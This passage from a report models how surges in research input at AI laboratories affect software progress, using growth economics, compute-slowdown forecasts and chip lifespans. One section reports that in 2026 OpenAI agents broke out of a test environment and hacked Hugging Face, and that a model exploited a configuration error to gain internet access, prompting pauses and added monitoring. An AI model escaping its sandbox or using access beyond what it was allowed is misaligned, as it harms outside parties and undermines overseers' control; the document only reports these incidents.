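A regression can distinguish lambda from beta only if R and A sometimes move differently, which they never do on a balanced growth path. If both triple every year, for example, setting lambda and beta to 1 fits the data exactly as well as setting both to 0.5, no matter how many years the data cover.

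For less extreme cases, Erdil and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the effective number of observations for estimating the two parameters separately is the actual number times 1 − rho², where rho is the correlation between ln(R) and ln(A). In US data on productivity and research since 1948, the correlation is 0.974, which reduces 67 annual observations to the equivalent of about three. The fitted lambda is 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, so plausible values range from zero to almost 3. If lambda is positive, the estimate of r is much more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

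Stockfish is more informative because the number of tests and the strength of the engine moved less closely together. Erdil and colleagues estimate a lambda of 0.39 and a beta of 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Their estimates for other software hardly narrow down lambda. For computer vision, the median is 1.41, but the 90 percent interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02. They also cite a meta-analysis of economic studies by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which finds fairly strong diminishing returns to simultaneous research effort. This supports a lambda below 1 but doesn't establish its value for AI.

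If the chess estimates held for the AI laboratory in the example, the transition would be slower than in either earlier case. On the last day of the surge, growth would be 40 percent above normal, but the software level would be only 21 percent above its baseline path. The level would eventually reach about 2.5 times its baseline path, and almost four fifths of that gain, in log points, would come after the surge. With input growing at 1.10 log points a year, the half-life of a small gap would be 1.6 years. Varying lambda by two standard errors either side of its estimate gives a half-life between 1.1 and 2.7 years.

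Applying the chess lambda to AI is questionable because the lambda measures the response to more tests, whereas the 0.86 log points a year measures growth in staff. Ten times as many automated tests may duplicate each other either more or less than ten times as many researchers would. No comparable estimate exists for the algorithms behind current AI models. A half-life of about half a year to two years is reasonable on this evidence, but that range is based on a single well-measured piece of software that is not a language model.

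A surge would help to estimate lambda, because it breaks the steady relation between R and A. In the example, growth peaks higher with a lambda of 1 than with 0.5, even though r is the same.

### Capital and research budgets that respond

The half-life formula takes the path of research input as given, but in a real laboratory, input depends on equipment that takes time to build and on budgets that managers can revise.

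The need for equipment can delay the surge in research input, because chips contribute only once they begin to run experiments. If a data centre takes a year to build, the surge in R starts a year after the surge in spending, and all the times in the tables count from the later date.

Capital can also slow the transition when better technology increases investment in capital and research. In the model of Le Van and colleagues, technology raises output, and fixed shares of output go to physical capital and to research. At the paper's baseline values, a small gap in the level of technology would have a half-life of about 18 years if capital stayed on its balanced path. When capital also adjusts, linearising the full model gives a half-life of about 19 years for the part of the gap that closes most slowly. The difference is small because technology has only a modest effect on output in this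 model, with an exponent of 0.1.

Simulations with this model also show that the effect depends on how research expands. Le Van and colleagues raise the share of savings that goes to research from 20 to 35 percent. Technology growth rises by up to 0.67 percentage points within ten years and eventually returns to its old rate. Output growth initially falls by up to 0.50 points, because less saving goes to physical capital. When they instead raise population growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, technology growth climbs gradually towards a rate 0.64 points higher, with no early peak. A surge in AI research begins like the population experiment, with research input growing faster, and ends like the savings experiment, with input at a higher level and technology growth returning to its old rate.

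When capital and technology both adjust, a single half-life cannot describe the whole transition because each approaches its long-run path at its own speed. Eicher and Turnovsky (1999) developed a general model of this kind, in which output and technology can have different long-run growth rates. Le Van and colleagues note that researchers establish convergence in such models by approximating them near the balanced path. This approximation is less reliable after a surge that has pushed growth far from normal.

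Research budgets may respond as well. Jones reports that Atkeson and Burstein (2019) find long transitions, consistent with his own half-lives, in models where the allocation of research changes during the transition. He also points to an algorithm by Trimborn, Koch and Steger (2008) for solving models in which firms or households choose these allocations optimally. At an AI laboratory, better software might bring in revenue that pays for more researchers, or managers might cut research when each further improvement costs more. Research input would then settle above or below three times its baseline, and the level gain would change with it.

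### The lag between discovery and release

A better algorithm reaches users only after a developer releases a model that uses it. If this always takes the same amount of time, the lag delays the visible effects of a surge without changing their size or the half-life. With a six-month lag, the algorithms in released models on the last day of the example surge date from halfway through it. If lambda and beta are both 1, those algorithms are 15 percent better than they would have been without the surge, while the laboratory's newest algorithms are 67 percent better. Growth in released models peaks half a year after the surge ends.

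In practice, some improvements go into an existing product within weeks, while others are released only after the next large training run. This variation in the lag spreads the acceleration over a longer period and lowers its peak. If the laboratory's own researchers also have to wait for a new model before they can build on a discovery, the lag affects research as well as what outsiders see.

### When technology overshoots

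The discrete-time model of Le Van and colleagues can produce cycles because the stock of knowledge in one period determines how much new knowledge appears in the next. After an overshoot, too few new ideas arrive to replace the knowledge that becomes obsolete, so the stock falls below its balanced path, and then too many arrive.

Such cycles require extreme parameter values. The main example of the model without research spending assumes that half of all knowledge becomes obsolete and population grows by 10 percent each period. Even then, the balanced path becomes unstable only when phi, which equals 1 − beta, falls below −2.96. If only 2 percent of knowledge becomes obsolete each period, phi must be below about −97. Estimates of phi for the US economy are near −2, and the chess estimate of beta corresponds to a phi of 0.52.

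## What follows if the extra input is withdrawn or input growth falls

A surge gives a lasting lead only if the laboratory keeps its research input above the baseline path afterwards. In the running example, the laboratory stays at three times its baseline input. It could instead keep growing its input at the faster rate, triple its input all at once, or give up the extra researchers and chips.

| Change in research input | Growth at once | Growth in the long run | Long-run level relative to baseline |
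|---|---|---|---|
| Input growth rises from n0 to n1 for good | No jump, then a climb | r × n1 | Rises without limit |
| Surge of length D | No jump, then a climb until the surge ends | r × n0 | e^(r (n1 − n0) D) |
| One-off step up by a factor m | Jumps by a factor m^lambda, then declines | r × n0 | m^r |
| Extra input, later taken away | Rises with the input, drops below normal at the withdrawal | r × n0 | 1 |

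Only a permanent increase in input growth changes the long-run growth rate. With an r of 1, if the surge in the example never ended, the level gain would eventually triple every year.

### A one-off step

When research input steps up by a factor of m, growth immediately rises by a factor of m^lambda, but the gain in level tends to a factor of m^r. A large jump in growth can therefore lead to a small gain in level. Jones considers the case where economic development in China, India and elsewhere triples the world's number of researchers. With his exponent of 1/3 for the effect of research on income, incomes would eventually be 3^(1/3), or 1.44, times as high, and a sevenfold increase in researchers would make them 1.91 times as high. If the tripling happened overnight and lambda were 1, growth from new ideas would triple at first, but incomes would eventually be only 44 percent higher.

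### When the extra input goes away

Suppose the laboratory returns to its baseline input on the day the surge ends, with lambda and beta both equal to 1. Its software is still 1.67 times as hard to improve as on the baseline path, but the laboratory now has only its baseline input. Growth therefore drops from 1.8 times its normal rate to 0.6 times (1/1.67).

| Years since the surge began | Baseline | Input withdrawn after one year | Level gain | Growth relative to normal | Lead in months |
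|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 29 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 81 | 83 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.3 |

The laboratory keeps the software gains it made during the surge. Its software level continues to rise and stays 2 above the baseline path, because the surge year added 4 instead of 2 and every later year adds the same amount as on the baseline path. This lead is large when the baseline is 3 but negligible once the baseline reaches 81. By then, a laboratory that had never expanded would find equally good algorithms only a few months later.

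With lambda and beta both at 0.5, the surge produces a smaller gain, which fades more slowly. Growth falls to 0.87 times its normal rate when the extra input is withdrawn, and the level gain declines from 1.33 to 1.19 after one year and 1.11 after two.

A partial withdrawal doesn't necessarily push growth below normal. If both parameters are 1 and the laboratory keeps twice its baseline input, growth drops from 1.8 to 1.2 times normal and the level gain continues to rise from 1.67 towards 2. If it keeps only 1.5 times its baseline input, growth drops to 0.9 times normal and the level gain falls back towards 1.5.

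The gain also fades if the laboratory keeps a fixed number of extra researchers and chips, because a lasting gain requires the extra input to grow in proportion to the rest of its input. At the end of the surge, the laboratory has 9 units of input instead of 3. If it keeps those 6 extra units but otherwise follows its original plan, it has 15 units instead of 9 a year later, and 33 instead of 27 the year after. Its input advantage shrinks from a factor of 3 to 1.67 and then 1.22. The level gain still reaches 1.95 one year after the surge, but it falls to 1.27 two years later and eventually disappears.

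### Slower input growth, constant input and shrinking input

If a laboratory keeps the input it has added but its input growth falls to a lower positive rate, growth in its software level eventually falls in the same proportion. Jones points to such a slowdown in the wider economy. Research employment in the United States grew 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. In the model, that implies a 38 percent fall in long-run growth if the lower rate persists. With a lambda of 1, the first half of that fall would take about 23 years. If an AI laboratory's input growth halved from 1.10 to 0.55 log points a year, the first half of the slowdown would take only nine months.

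If input stops growing altogether, the growth rate t years later is:

g(t) = g0 / (1 + beta × g0 × t)

Once input stops growing, the growth rate of AI progress halves after 1 / (beta × g0) years. For a laboratory on its baseline path, beta × g0 equals lambda × n0, so this takes 1 / (lambda × n0) years, where n0 is input growth before the stop. With n0 at 1.10, growth halves after 11 months if lambda is 1 and after 22 months if lambda is 0.5.

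After a surge, growth starts at a higher rate and falls faster. With both parameters at 1, the growth rate halves in six months if the laboratory freezes its input on the last day of the surge. The level gain still rises from 1.67 to 1.92 over the first five months, because the laboratory has more input than on its baseline path. But input on the baseline path continues to triple each year, and the software level on that path overtakes the laboratory's less than two years after the surge.

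With constant input, the technology level rises without limit, even if beta is above 1 and each year adds less than the one before. This path falls between exponential growth and stagnation. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, object to treating all growth slower than exponential as stagnation.

This holds only while research continues. Groth and colleagues study a case with a constant population and a planner who gives less weight to the future than to the present. As new discoveries take more work, the planner eventually moves everyone out of research, and the economy stagnates. A laboratory with a fixed total budget could have the same incentive to shift people and chips from research to products.

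The outcome is different when research input shrinks. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asks what happens if the world's population, and with it the number of researchers, declines at a constant rate eta. The technology level then approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = A0 × (1 + beta × g0 / (lambda × eta))^(1/beta)

A0 and g0 are the level and growth rate when the decline begins. The ceiling is the level that software would reach in 1 / (lambda × eta) years if input stayed constant. For example, if lambda and beta are both 1, growth starts at 1.10 log points a year and input shrinks by 0.10 log points a year, then all future research equals ten years of research at today's scale, and the software level can rise at most 12-fold.

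For the whole economy, Jones assumes that productivity initially grows by 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year. Income per person then levels off 60 to 90 percent above its starting point, depending on lambda and beta. Even if beta were zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find, income per person would still level off, at 170 percent above its starting point.

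### Forecasts for a slowdown in compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) apply the growth equation to a fall in input growth at OpenAI. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric devised by METR, which tests AI systems. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50 percent time horizon doubled about every seven months.

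Their model makes the horizon depend on training compute multiplied by the software level. The software level follows the growth equation, with experimental compute as the only research input. Compute therefore affects the horizon twice, through larger training runs and through better algorithms:

growth of horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute increases by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. If the two kinds of compute grow at the same rate and e is constant, halving that rate halves the horizon's growth rate.

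To check whether e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute, a single value of about 0.45 fit both families well, which means ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. They do not consider this result decisive, because it covers only two families and the horizon may rise more slowly at the largest sizes. The comparison also tests only the effect of training compute, not how experimental compute affects algorithms.

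The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. AI then reaches a 50 percent horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it reaches a one-month horizon seven years later than the old trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. The delays are also longer if e declines as compute grows. In that case, a 50 percent horizon of one week is delayed by seven years instead of two.

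The forecast omits the transition on the grounds that its half-life is only months. This makes the estimated delays slightly too long, because algorithms would keep improving faster than their new balanced rate for a while. If compute growth halved, this would add ln(2)/beta log points to the software level. At the slower pace of progress, that gain equals about six months of progress if beta is 1 and a little over a year if beta is 0.5, which is small compared with delays of four to seven years.

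Including staff makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth while staff growth continues would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. A larger uncertainty is whether AI systems will take over enough research to speed up progress without more compute, a possibility the model excludes. The dates also depend on the seven-month doubling time. If the horizon had been growing faster before the slowdown, every milestone would come sooner.

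### Which inputs a laboratory can keep

Laboratories have to replace chips and staff just to keep their input at the same level. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that put the annual chip failure rate at 9 percent. Critics in the same article expect AI chips to last two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. Older chips may also become too expensive to run before they fail. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a limited power supply can earn more by using that power for newer, more efficient chips.

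Other evidence suggests that chips last longer. Goedecke notes that Google claims some of its eight-year-old AI chips are still in full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

Chip wear matters little while a laboratory expands quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. A laboratory that triples its stock of chips every year bought only 4 percent of them more than three years ago. But if it stopped buying chips, its input would shrink as they wore out instead of staying constant. With an annual failure rate of 9 percent, chips as the only input and both parameters at 1, a laboratory starting on the baseline path could raise its software level at most 13-fold. If every chip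 stopped working after three years, the limit would be about fourfold, even if all the laboratory's chips were new when it stopped buying them.

When researchers leave, research input falls until the laboratory replaces them, and it may fall by more than the drop in headcount if the replacements need training.

A laboratory can also raise its research input by moving chips from serving customers to research, but only up to a limit. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, so moving all of it to research would double research compute once. For Anthropic, Epoch AI derives 2025 compute costs of $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Research already took 60 percent of the total, so a complete shift would multiply research compute by 1.7. If compute were the only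 input and its baseline tripled every year, the shift would give OpenAI a lead of about seven and a half months and Anthropic about five and a half, but each company would keep its lead only while it had no paying users.

A laboratory's share of the world's AI chips also cannot rise indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the global stock tripled. Once OpenAI's share stopped rising, its compute could grow only as fast as the global stock. At the 2025 rates, its compute growth would fall from 1.39 to 1.10 log points a year, and long-run software growth would fall by about a fifth if compute were the only input.

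### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI twice interrupted part of its research because of security incidents. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

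The second interruption came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

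In the model, a pause is a brief withdrawal of input. Suppose a laboratory on the baseline path of the running example stopped all research for two weeks, with both parameters at 1. At the end of the pause, its software level would be 4.1 percent below the baseline path. Growth would then resume at a rate 4 percent above normal, because slightly less advanced software is easier to improve. The shortfall would shrink to 1.4 percent after a year. A complete stop of 11 days would cause an initial shortfall of 3.3 percent.

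This recovery requires hiring and chip deliveries to continue on schedule during the pause. If they were also delayed by two weeks, research input and the software level would both stay two weeks behind their original paths.

OpenAI probably lost less research input than it would have in a complete stop. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI spends most of its research compute budget on work such as experiments, and only a small share on final training runs. A laboratory that pauses a final training run can use some of its chips for experiments, although the pause may still delay the model's release. But the July incident also led OpenAI to halt some experiments in which models could run code or reach the internet, and the company acknowledged delays to its research.

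The new safeguards could delay progress more than the pauses, because they use compute permanently. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute its models use in the monitored work. If all research compute went to monitored work and total compute stayed the same, research input would fall by a sixth, and the software level would eventually be two months behind its baseline path. If only a quarter of research compute went to monitored work, the lasting delay would still be about 16 days.

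## Theories in which faster growth would persist, and the evidence

Growth returns to its old rate after a surge only if ideas get harder to find, that is, if beta is positive. Economists have two kinds of model in which beta is zero. In both, a laboratory that kept its added researchers and chips could keep its faster growth. The data clearly contradict the older kind. The newer kind fits some economy-wide data well but fits the history of single technologies, such as computer chips, badly.

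### First-generation models

Romer's model belongs to the first generation of endogenous growth models, from around 1990. With beta at zero, growth depends on how much research a laboratory does, not on how fast its research expands. Suppose a laboratory with a constant research team progresses at 1.10 log points a year and lambda is 1. If it triples the team, growth rises permanently to 3.30 log points a year. Its software then improves 27-fold every year instead of threefold, so the level gain multiplies by nine every year.

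Steadily growing research input leads to absurd results in these models. The laboratory in the running example triples its input every year even without a surge. With beta at zero and lambda at 1, its growth rate would also triple every year. After three years the rate would reach 30 log points, which means its software would be improving several trillion-fold a year. Economists call this dependence of growth on the amount of research a scale effect.

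### Schumpeterian models

Young, Peretto, Howitt and others published a second generation of models in 1998 and 1999, called Schumpeterian models, that keep beta at zero but remove the scale effect. In these models, a larger population starts more firms, and each firm does research on its own product. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, research per product stays the same, and so does growth.

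Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, write the competing theories as special cases of one equation. In the present notation it is:

growth rate of A = theta × (R / Q)^lambda × A^(−beta)

In the long run, the number of products, Q, is proportional to L^k, where L is the population and k is approximately the percentage increase in Q when L rises by 1%.

| Theory | beta | k | Long-run growth after a lasting tripling of research input, lambda = 1 |
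|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0 | 0 | Three times what it would have been |
| Semi-endogenous | Above 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Hybrid | Above 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Unchanged |
| Schumpeterian | 0 | 1 | Three times what it would have been |

Supporters of Schumpeterian models accept that technology becomes more complex. Ha and Howitt argue that progress can offset this added complexity because it also gives researchers more and better equipment, and because advances that make workers more productive in manufacturing also make them more productive in research.

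In Schumpeterian models, growth depends on research intensity, which is research relative to the size of the economy. If lambda were 1, a country that permanently raised its research spending from 2 to 3 percent of GDP would permanently raise its growth rate by half. In a semi-endogenous model, the same policy would raise growth only temporarily.

The two theories give very different results in the running example. Suppose the number of products also triples every year, so that research per product is constant on the baseline path, and the surge does not affect the number of products. With lambda at 1, the results are as follows.

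| Years since the surge began | Growth relative to normal, semi-endogenous (beta = 1) | Level gain, semi-endogenous | Growth relative to normal, Schumpeterian | Level gain, Schumpeterian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 1.20 |
| 1 (surge ends) | 1.80 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 2.56 | 3.00 | 22 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 200 |

Halfway through the surge, the two models' software levels differ by only about 4 percent. They diverge widely after the surge, because growth falls back in one model and stays at three times its normal rate in the other.

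The Schumpeterian result holds only if the laboratory concentrates its added input on the products it would have had anyway. If it spread the input over three times as many products, research per product and growth would immediately return to their baselines.

It also requires beta to be exactly zero and k to be exactly 1. If beta is zero but k is below 1, growth accelerates for as long as the population grows. If beta is even slightly positive, a lasting rise in research intensity eventually produces only a level gain. Ha and Howitt report that Jones calls this pair of requirements a "double knife-edge".

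In practice, a very small beta could be hard to distinguish from zero. With a beta of 0.05 and normal growth of 1.10 log points a year, a small gap between actual and normal growth would take almost 13 years to halve, so a laboratory planning five years ahead could treat its faster growth as permanent.

### When both mechanisms operate

Research might become harder as technology advances, and its effect on growth might also depend on how thinly it is spread over products. Cozzi (2023), in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?*, combines the two mechanisms in a model where the growth rate can be any increasing function of two components. One is the growth rate from the semi-endogenous equation, and the other depends only on the share of the labour force in research.

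The long-run result depends on whether growth can continue without the semi-endogenous component. Cozzi proves that if it cannot, any steady state has the semi-endogenous growth rate, r times n, even if economists have overlooked a third source of growth.

If growth can continue without that component, the long-run rate is the higher of r times n and the rate that the research share sustains alone. For example, if the research share alone sustains 1 percent a year and r is one third, the research share determines long-run growth unless the population grows by more than 3 percent a year. At an AI laboratory whose input grows by 1.10 log points a year, with an r of 1, research intensity alone would have to sustain more than 1.10 log points a year to determine the long-run rate.

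Cozzi also offers a way to tell which case applies. If the population halves while the same share of people does research, the fully endogenous component does not change, because it depends only on that share. If fewer researchers still always produce fewer new ideas, the semi-endogenous component must be indispensable, and the long-run rate is r times n.

### Research has grown faster than productivity

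US data count against the first-generation models. Jones observed in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while neither productivity nor output per person had grown any faster. With beta at zero and lambda at 1, productivity growth should have risen fivefold, and even with lambda at 0.5 it should have more than doubled.

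Schumpeterian models pass this test, because the number of products may have grown as fast as the number of researchers. To test these models, economists need data on single products or technologies, where extra research cannot be spread across new product lines. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb collected such data in 2020 for chips, crops, medical treatments and individual firms. They compared research effort with the rate of improvement in each to test whether beta is zero. Jones summarises their results.

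Chip density is the clearest case. The research effort behind Moore's Law rose 18-fold, but density's growth rate stayed the same. If beta were zero and lambda were 1, density would have been growing 18 times as fast by the end of the period. Beta is estimated at about 0.2 if lambda is 1, and would be 0.1 if lambda were 0.5. It would be zero only if extra research had no effect at all.

Bloom and colleagues found a positive beta in almost every case they studied. Beta is lowest for Moore's Law and highest for corn and soybeans, at around 6 or 7. The individual cases average about 3, close to the value for the US economy as a whole.

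These results are evidence against Schumpeterian models as descriptions of single technologies. AI software is also a single technology in this sense, so the evidence on chips is more relevant to it than data on whole economies. The chess engine Stockfish is even more similar to AI software, and its estimated beta is also clearly above zero.

The evidence is less conclusive for economy-wide growth. Cozzi points out that falling research productivity shows that the semi-endogenous mechanism is present, but not that it determines the long-run growth rate. New products could sustain overall growth even if each existing product became harder to improve.

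### Ha and Howitt's contrary tests

Ha and Howitt made a similar comparison to argue against semi-endogenous theory. In that theory, steady productivity growth requires steadily growing research, so slower growth in research should eventually slow productivity growth. They report that the growth rate of the research workforce fell more than threefold after the early 1950s, while US productivity growth showed no trend.

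| Measure, 1950 or 1953 to 2000 | Average, percent | Trend, percentage points per year | p-value of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | 1.40 | −0.01 | 0.614 |
| Growth of research workers, five leading industrial countries | 4.73 | −0.14 | below 0.001 |
| Growth of research workers, United States | 4.20 | −0.13 | 0.012 |
| Growth of US research spending, adjusted for productivity | 3.69 | −0.15 | 0.085 |
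| US research spending as a share of GDP | 2.43 | 0.01 | 0.160 |
| US research workers as a share of employment | 0.67 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

Productivity growth slowed between 1964 and 1975, then rose until 2000. Semi-endogenous theory doesn't fit this pattern, because it implies that when input growth is falling, productivity growth either declines continuously or rises and then declines. In Schumpeterian theory, constant growth requires constant research intensity, and research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP from 1957 to 2000. But the share of workers in research rose, so whether the evidence supports Schumpeterian theory depends on how intensity is measured.

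A second test looks for cointegration. Two series that both drift over time are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them does not drift. In semi-endogenous theory, the logarithms of productivity and research input should be cointegrated when productivity growth is steady. Ha and Howitt found no cointegration for any of their three measures of research input. In Schumpeterian theory, research intensity should not drift, and all seven of their intensity measures passed that test.

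In a third test, Ha and Howitt fitted both theories to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then forecast productivity up to 2000 using the actual research figures for the later years. Over twelve forecasts, the average error was 8.51 for semi-endogenous theory and 4.35 for Schumpeterian theory. Semi-endogenous theory kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising. When Ha and Howitt fitted the theories to the whole period, however, neither fit the data much better than a straight line.

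These tests are not decisive. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that failing to find cointegration does not prove its absence, and that the entire half-century may have been a transition. But they argue that a theory with such long transitions would be untestable and of little use for policy. Their data also end in 2000, and Jones notes that US growth has slowed since around 2003. The slowdown in the semi-endogenous forecasts may therefore have come later than predicted.

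### Later tests

Most published comparisons support Ha and Howitt's conclusion. *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Herzer, 2020) reviews 17 studies, including theirs. Nine support Schumpeterian models, three support the hybrid and one supports semi-endogenous growth. Three are largely inconsistent with all of these theories, and one is evidence against semi-endogenous growth but not for Schumpeterian models.

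Herzer finds serious flaws in all 17 studies. Many use patents to measure knowledge, although the number of patents has grown far faster than the economy. The US stock of patent applications grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1980 and 2014. If that stock measured knowledge, output per worker should have grown by 4.3 percent a year, but it grew by 1.6 percent.

Other studies fill long gaps in their research data by interpolation. Errors in the filled-in values can hide a real relationship between research and productivity, which biases the test against semi-endogenous theory. According to Herzer, the source that Ha and Howitt cite for the number of research workers since 1950 covers only 1979 to 1997, with many gaps.

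The tests for drift can also mislead. The share of US workers in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, so it clearly drifted. Yet Herzer found no drift when he applied a standard test with one lag, the number that the usual selection rules choose, and found drift when he used four lags. The difference matters because Schumpeterian theory cannot explain steady growth if research intensity keeps rising.

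Herzer's own tests use productivity and actual counts of researchers for the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014. The share of workers in research rose strongly over this period but productivity growth did not, and he finds strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth. His data cover 35 years, which is short for testing a theory in which transitions last decades.

He also points out that a positive correlation between research intensity and growth, which many studies treat as support for Schumpeterian theory, fits semi-endogenous theory too. In a semi-endogenous model, any temporary rise in research intensity speeds up growth temporarily.

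*New results and a model of scale effects on growth* (Luintel and Pourpourides, 2026) tests for scale effects in 19 rich countries from 1965 to 2016 and 26 emerging economies from 1988 to 2016. It relates annual growth to the number of researchers and to capital spending on research. In the rich countries, neither measure has a significant effect on growth in productivity or income per person. In the emerging economies, both have positive estimated effects, though two of the four estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level.

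The effects in emerging economies are large. Taken at face value, doubling the number of researchers goes with 3.1 percentage points more growth in income per person, which is more than the group's average growth of 2.7 percent. With China and India excluded, the effect of researchers is no longer significant, but the effect of capital spending is.

Luintel and Pourpourides attribute the contrast between emerging and rich countries to transitions. In their semi-endogenous model, more research raises growth noticeably while a country is still accumulating technology, but hardly at all once it is close to its balanced growth path. A laboratory in a surge resembles the emerging economies because it too is away from its balanced growth path. The result for rich countries is evidence against the first-generation models, but it does not help to choose between semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian theory,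 since neither implies a permanent scale effect in those countries.

### US growth since 1950 as a long surge

If semi-endogenous theory is right, the United States has been in a surge for more than half a century. Jones divides the roughly 2 percent annual growth in income per person since 1950 into the following sources.

| Source | Percentage points a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rising share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
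| Longer schooling | 0.5 | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
| Better allocation of workers and capital | 0.3 | No further gain once the allocation is optimal |
| More people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| Population growth | 0.3 | None within the model |

More than 80 percent of this growth came from sources that must eventually run out. Schooling is the closest to doing so. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in education and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but graduation rates have been flat since the 1990s. Once all the temporary sources run out, growth in living standards would fall from 2 to 0.3 percent a year.

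Jones's accounting does not test the theory because it assumes the theory is true. Jones subtracts the other sources of growth and attributes the remaining 1 percentage point a year to new ideas. He then divides that point between population growth and the rising research share by assuming an r of one third. With an r of 0.5, the two would contribute half a point each. Ha and Howitt's regression of US productivity on the number of researchers gives an r of 0.26, which would make the research share's contribution slightly larger than Jones estimates.

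Growth could look steady throughout because research input grew steadily, by 3 percent a year in Jones's rough calculation. Growth from ideas then stays at 1 percent a year as long as the share of people in research keeps rising. Herzer, following Jones, calls this a constant growth path to distinguish it from a balanced growth path, which looks the same in a chart of productivity but has a constant research share and could continue indefinitely.

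This explanation works only if the expansion began well before 1950. If lambda were 1 and research input had grown by 1 percent a year until 1950 and by 3 percent a year afterward, growth from ideas would have risen from 0.33 percent a year in 1950 to 0.69 percent in 2000. That acceleration would be visible. Data from Bloom and colleagues do show research effort rising from the 1930s.

Under Schumpeterian theory, the same history is no reason to expect a slowdown. Research spending has been a fairly constant share of GDP, so growth could continue at its old rate for as long as that share holds. The theory fits less well with the share of workers in research, which roughly tripled without speeding up growth.

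### Surges in public research

The largest deliberate expansion of research by the US government was the build-up of space and defence research in the 1950s and early 1960s, when these two fields accounted for more than half of all US research in some years. Productivity growth slowed from 1964 and picked up again only after 1975, but many other things changed in those decades. Most of what the space and defence sectors produce has no market price, so their own productivity is hard to measure, and benefits to other industries may have taken many years to appear.

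The build-up in space and defence research also affects the choice between theories. When Ha and Howitt leave this research out, the growth of the research workforce no longer has a significant downward trend, and research spending rises as a share of GDP. They concede that these trends would fit semi-endogenous theory better than the Schumpeterian theory they favour. Their forecasts and most of their cointegration tests still support Schumpeterian theory. They also prefer to include military research because it contributed so much to modern computers and aircraft.

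Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, study many smaller changes in funding instead of one large programme. They classify all significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five major federal agencies and estimate how productivity responds. More funding for non-defence research leads to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher productivity in the business sector. The 2025 version of the paper puts the return on this research at 140 to 210 percent, down from 150 to 300 percent in an earlier version.

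A high estimated return to public research is good evidence that the research raises productivity, but it is compatible with either a higher level of productivity or faster growth. The return comes from an estimate of how much output rises with the accumulated stock of public research. Because that estimate relates the level of output to the level of the research stock, it cannot show whether a larger research budget would permanently raise growth.

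Tracking how productivity responds to a change in research input could in principle distinguish semi-endogenous from Schumpeterian models, but the difference takes decades to appear in a whole economy. Suppose research input normally grows by 3 percent a year, productivity grows by 1 percent, and lambda is 1. A permanent 10 percent increase in research input would raise productivity by about 0.9 percent after ten years in a semi-endogenous model and by 1.0 percent in a Schumpeterian one. After twenty years, the gains would be 1.5 and 2.0 percent. Other influences on productivity could easily hide such small differences.

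A single programme, such as the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget, would be even harder to interpret because it affects a smaller part of the economy. Clancy also cautions in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from one programme may not be representative of public research in general.

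## Research inputs at AI companies and how fast they have grown

Research input at AI companies combines staff, chips and agent compute, which is the chips that run AI systems doing research work such as writing code. Staff and chips have at least doubled each year recently, whereas a 10 percent increase in research input is large for a national economy.

### Why spending shares serve as weights

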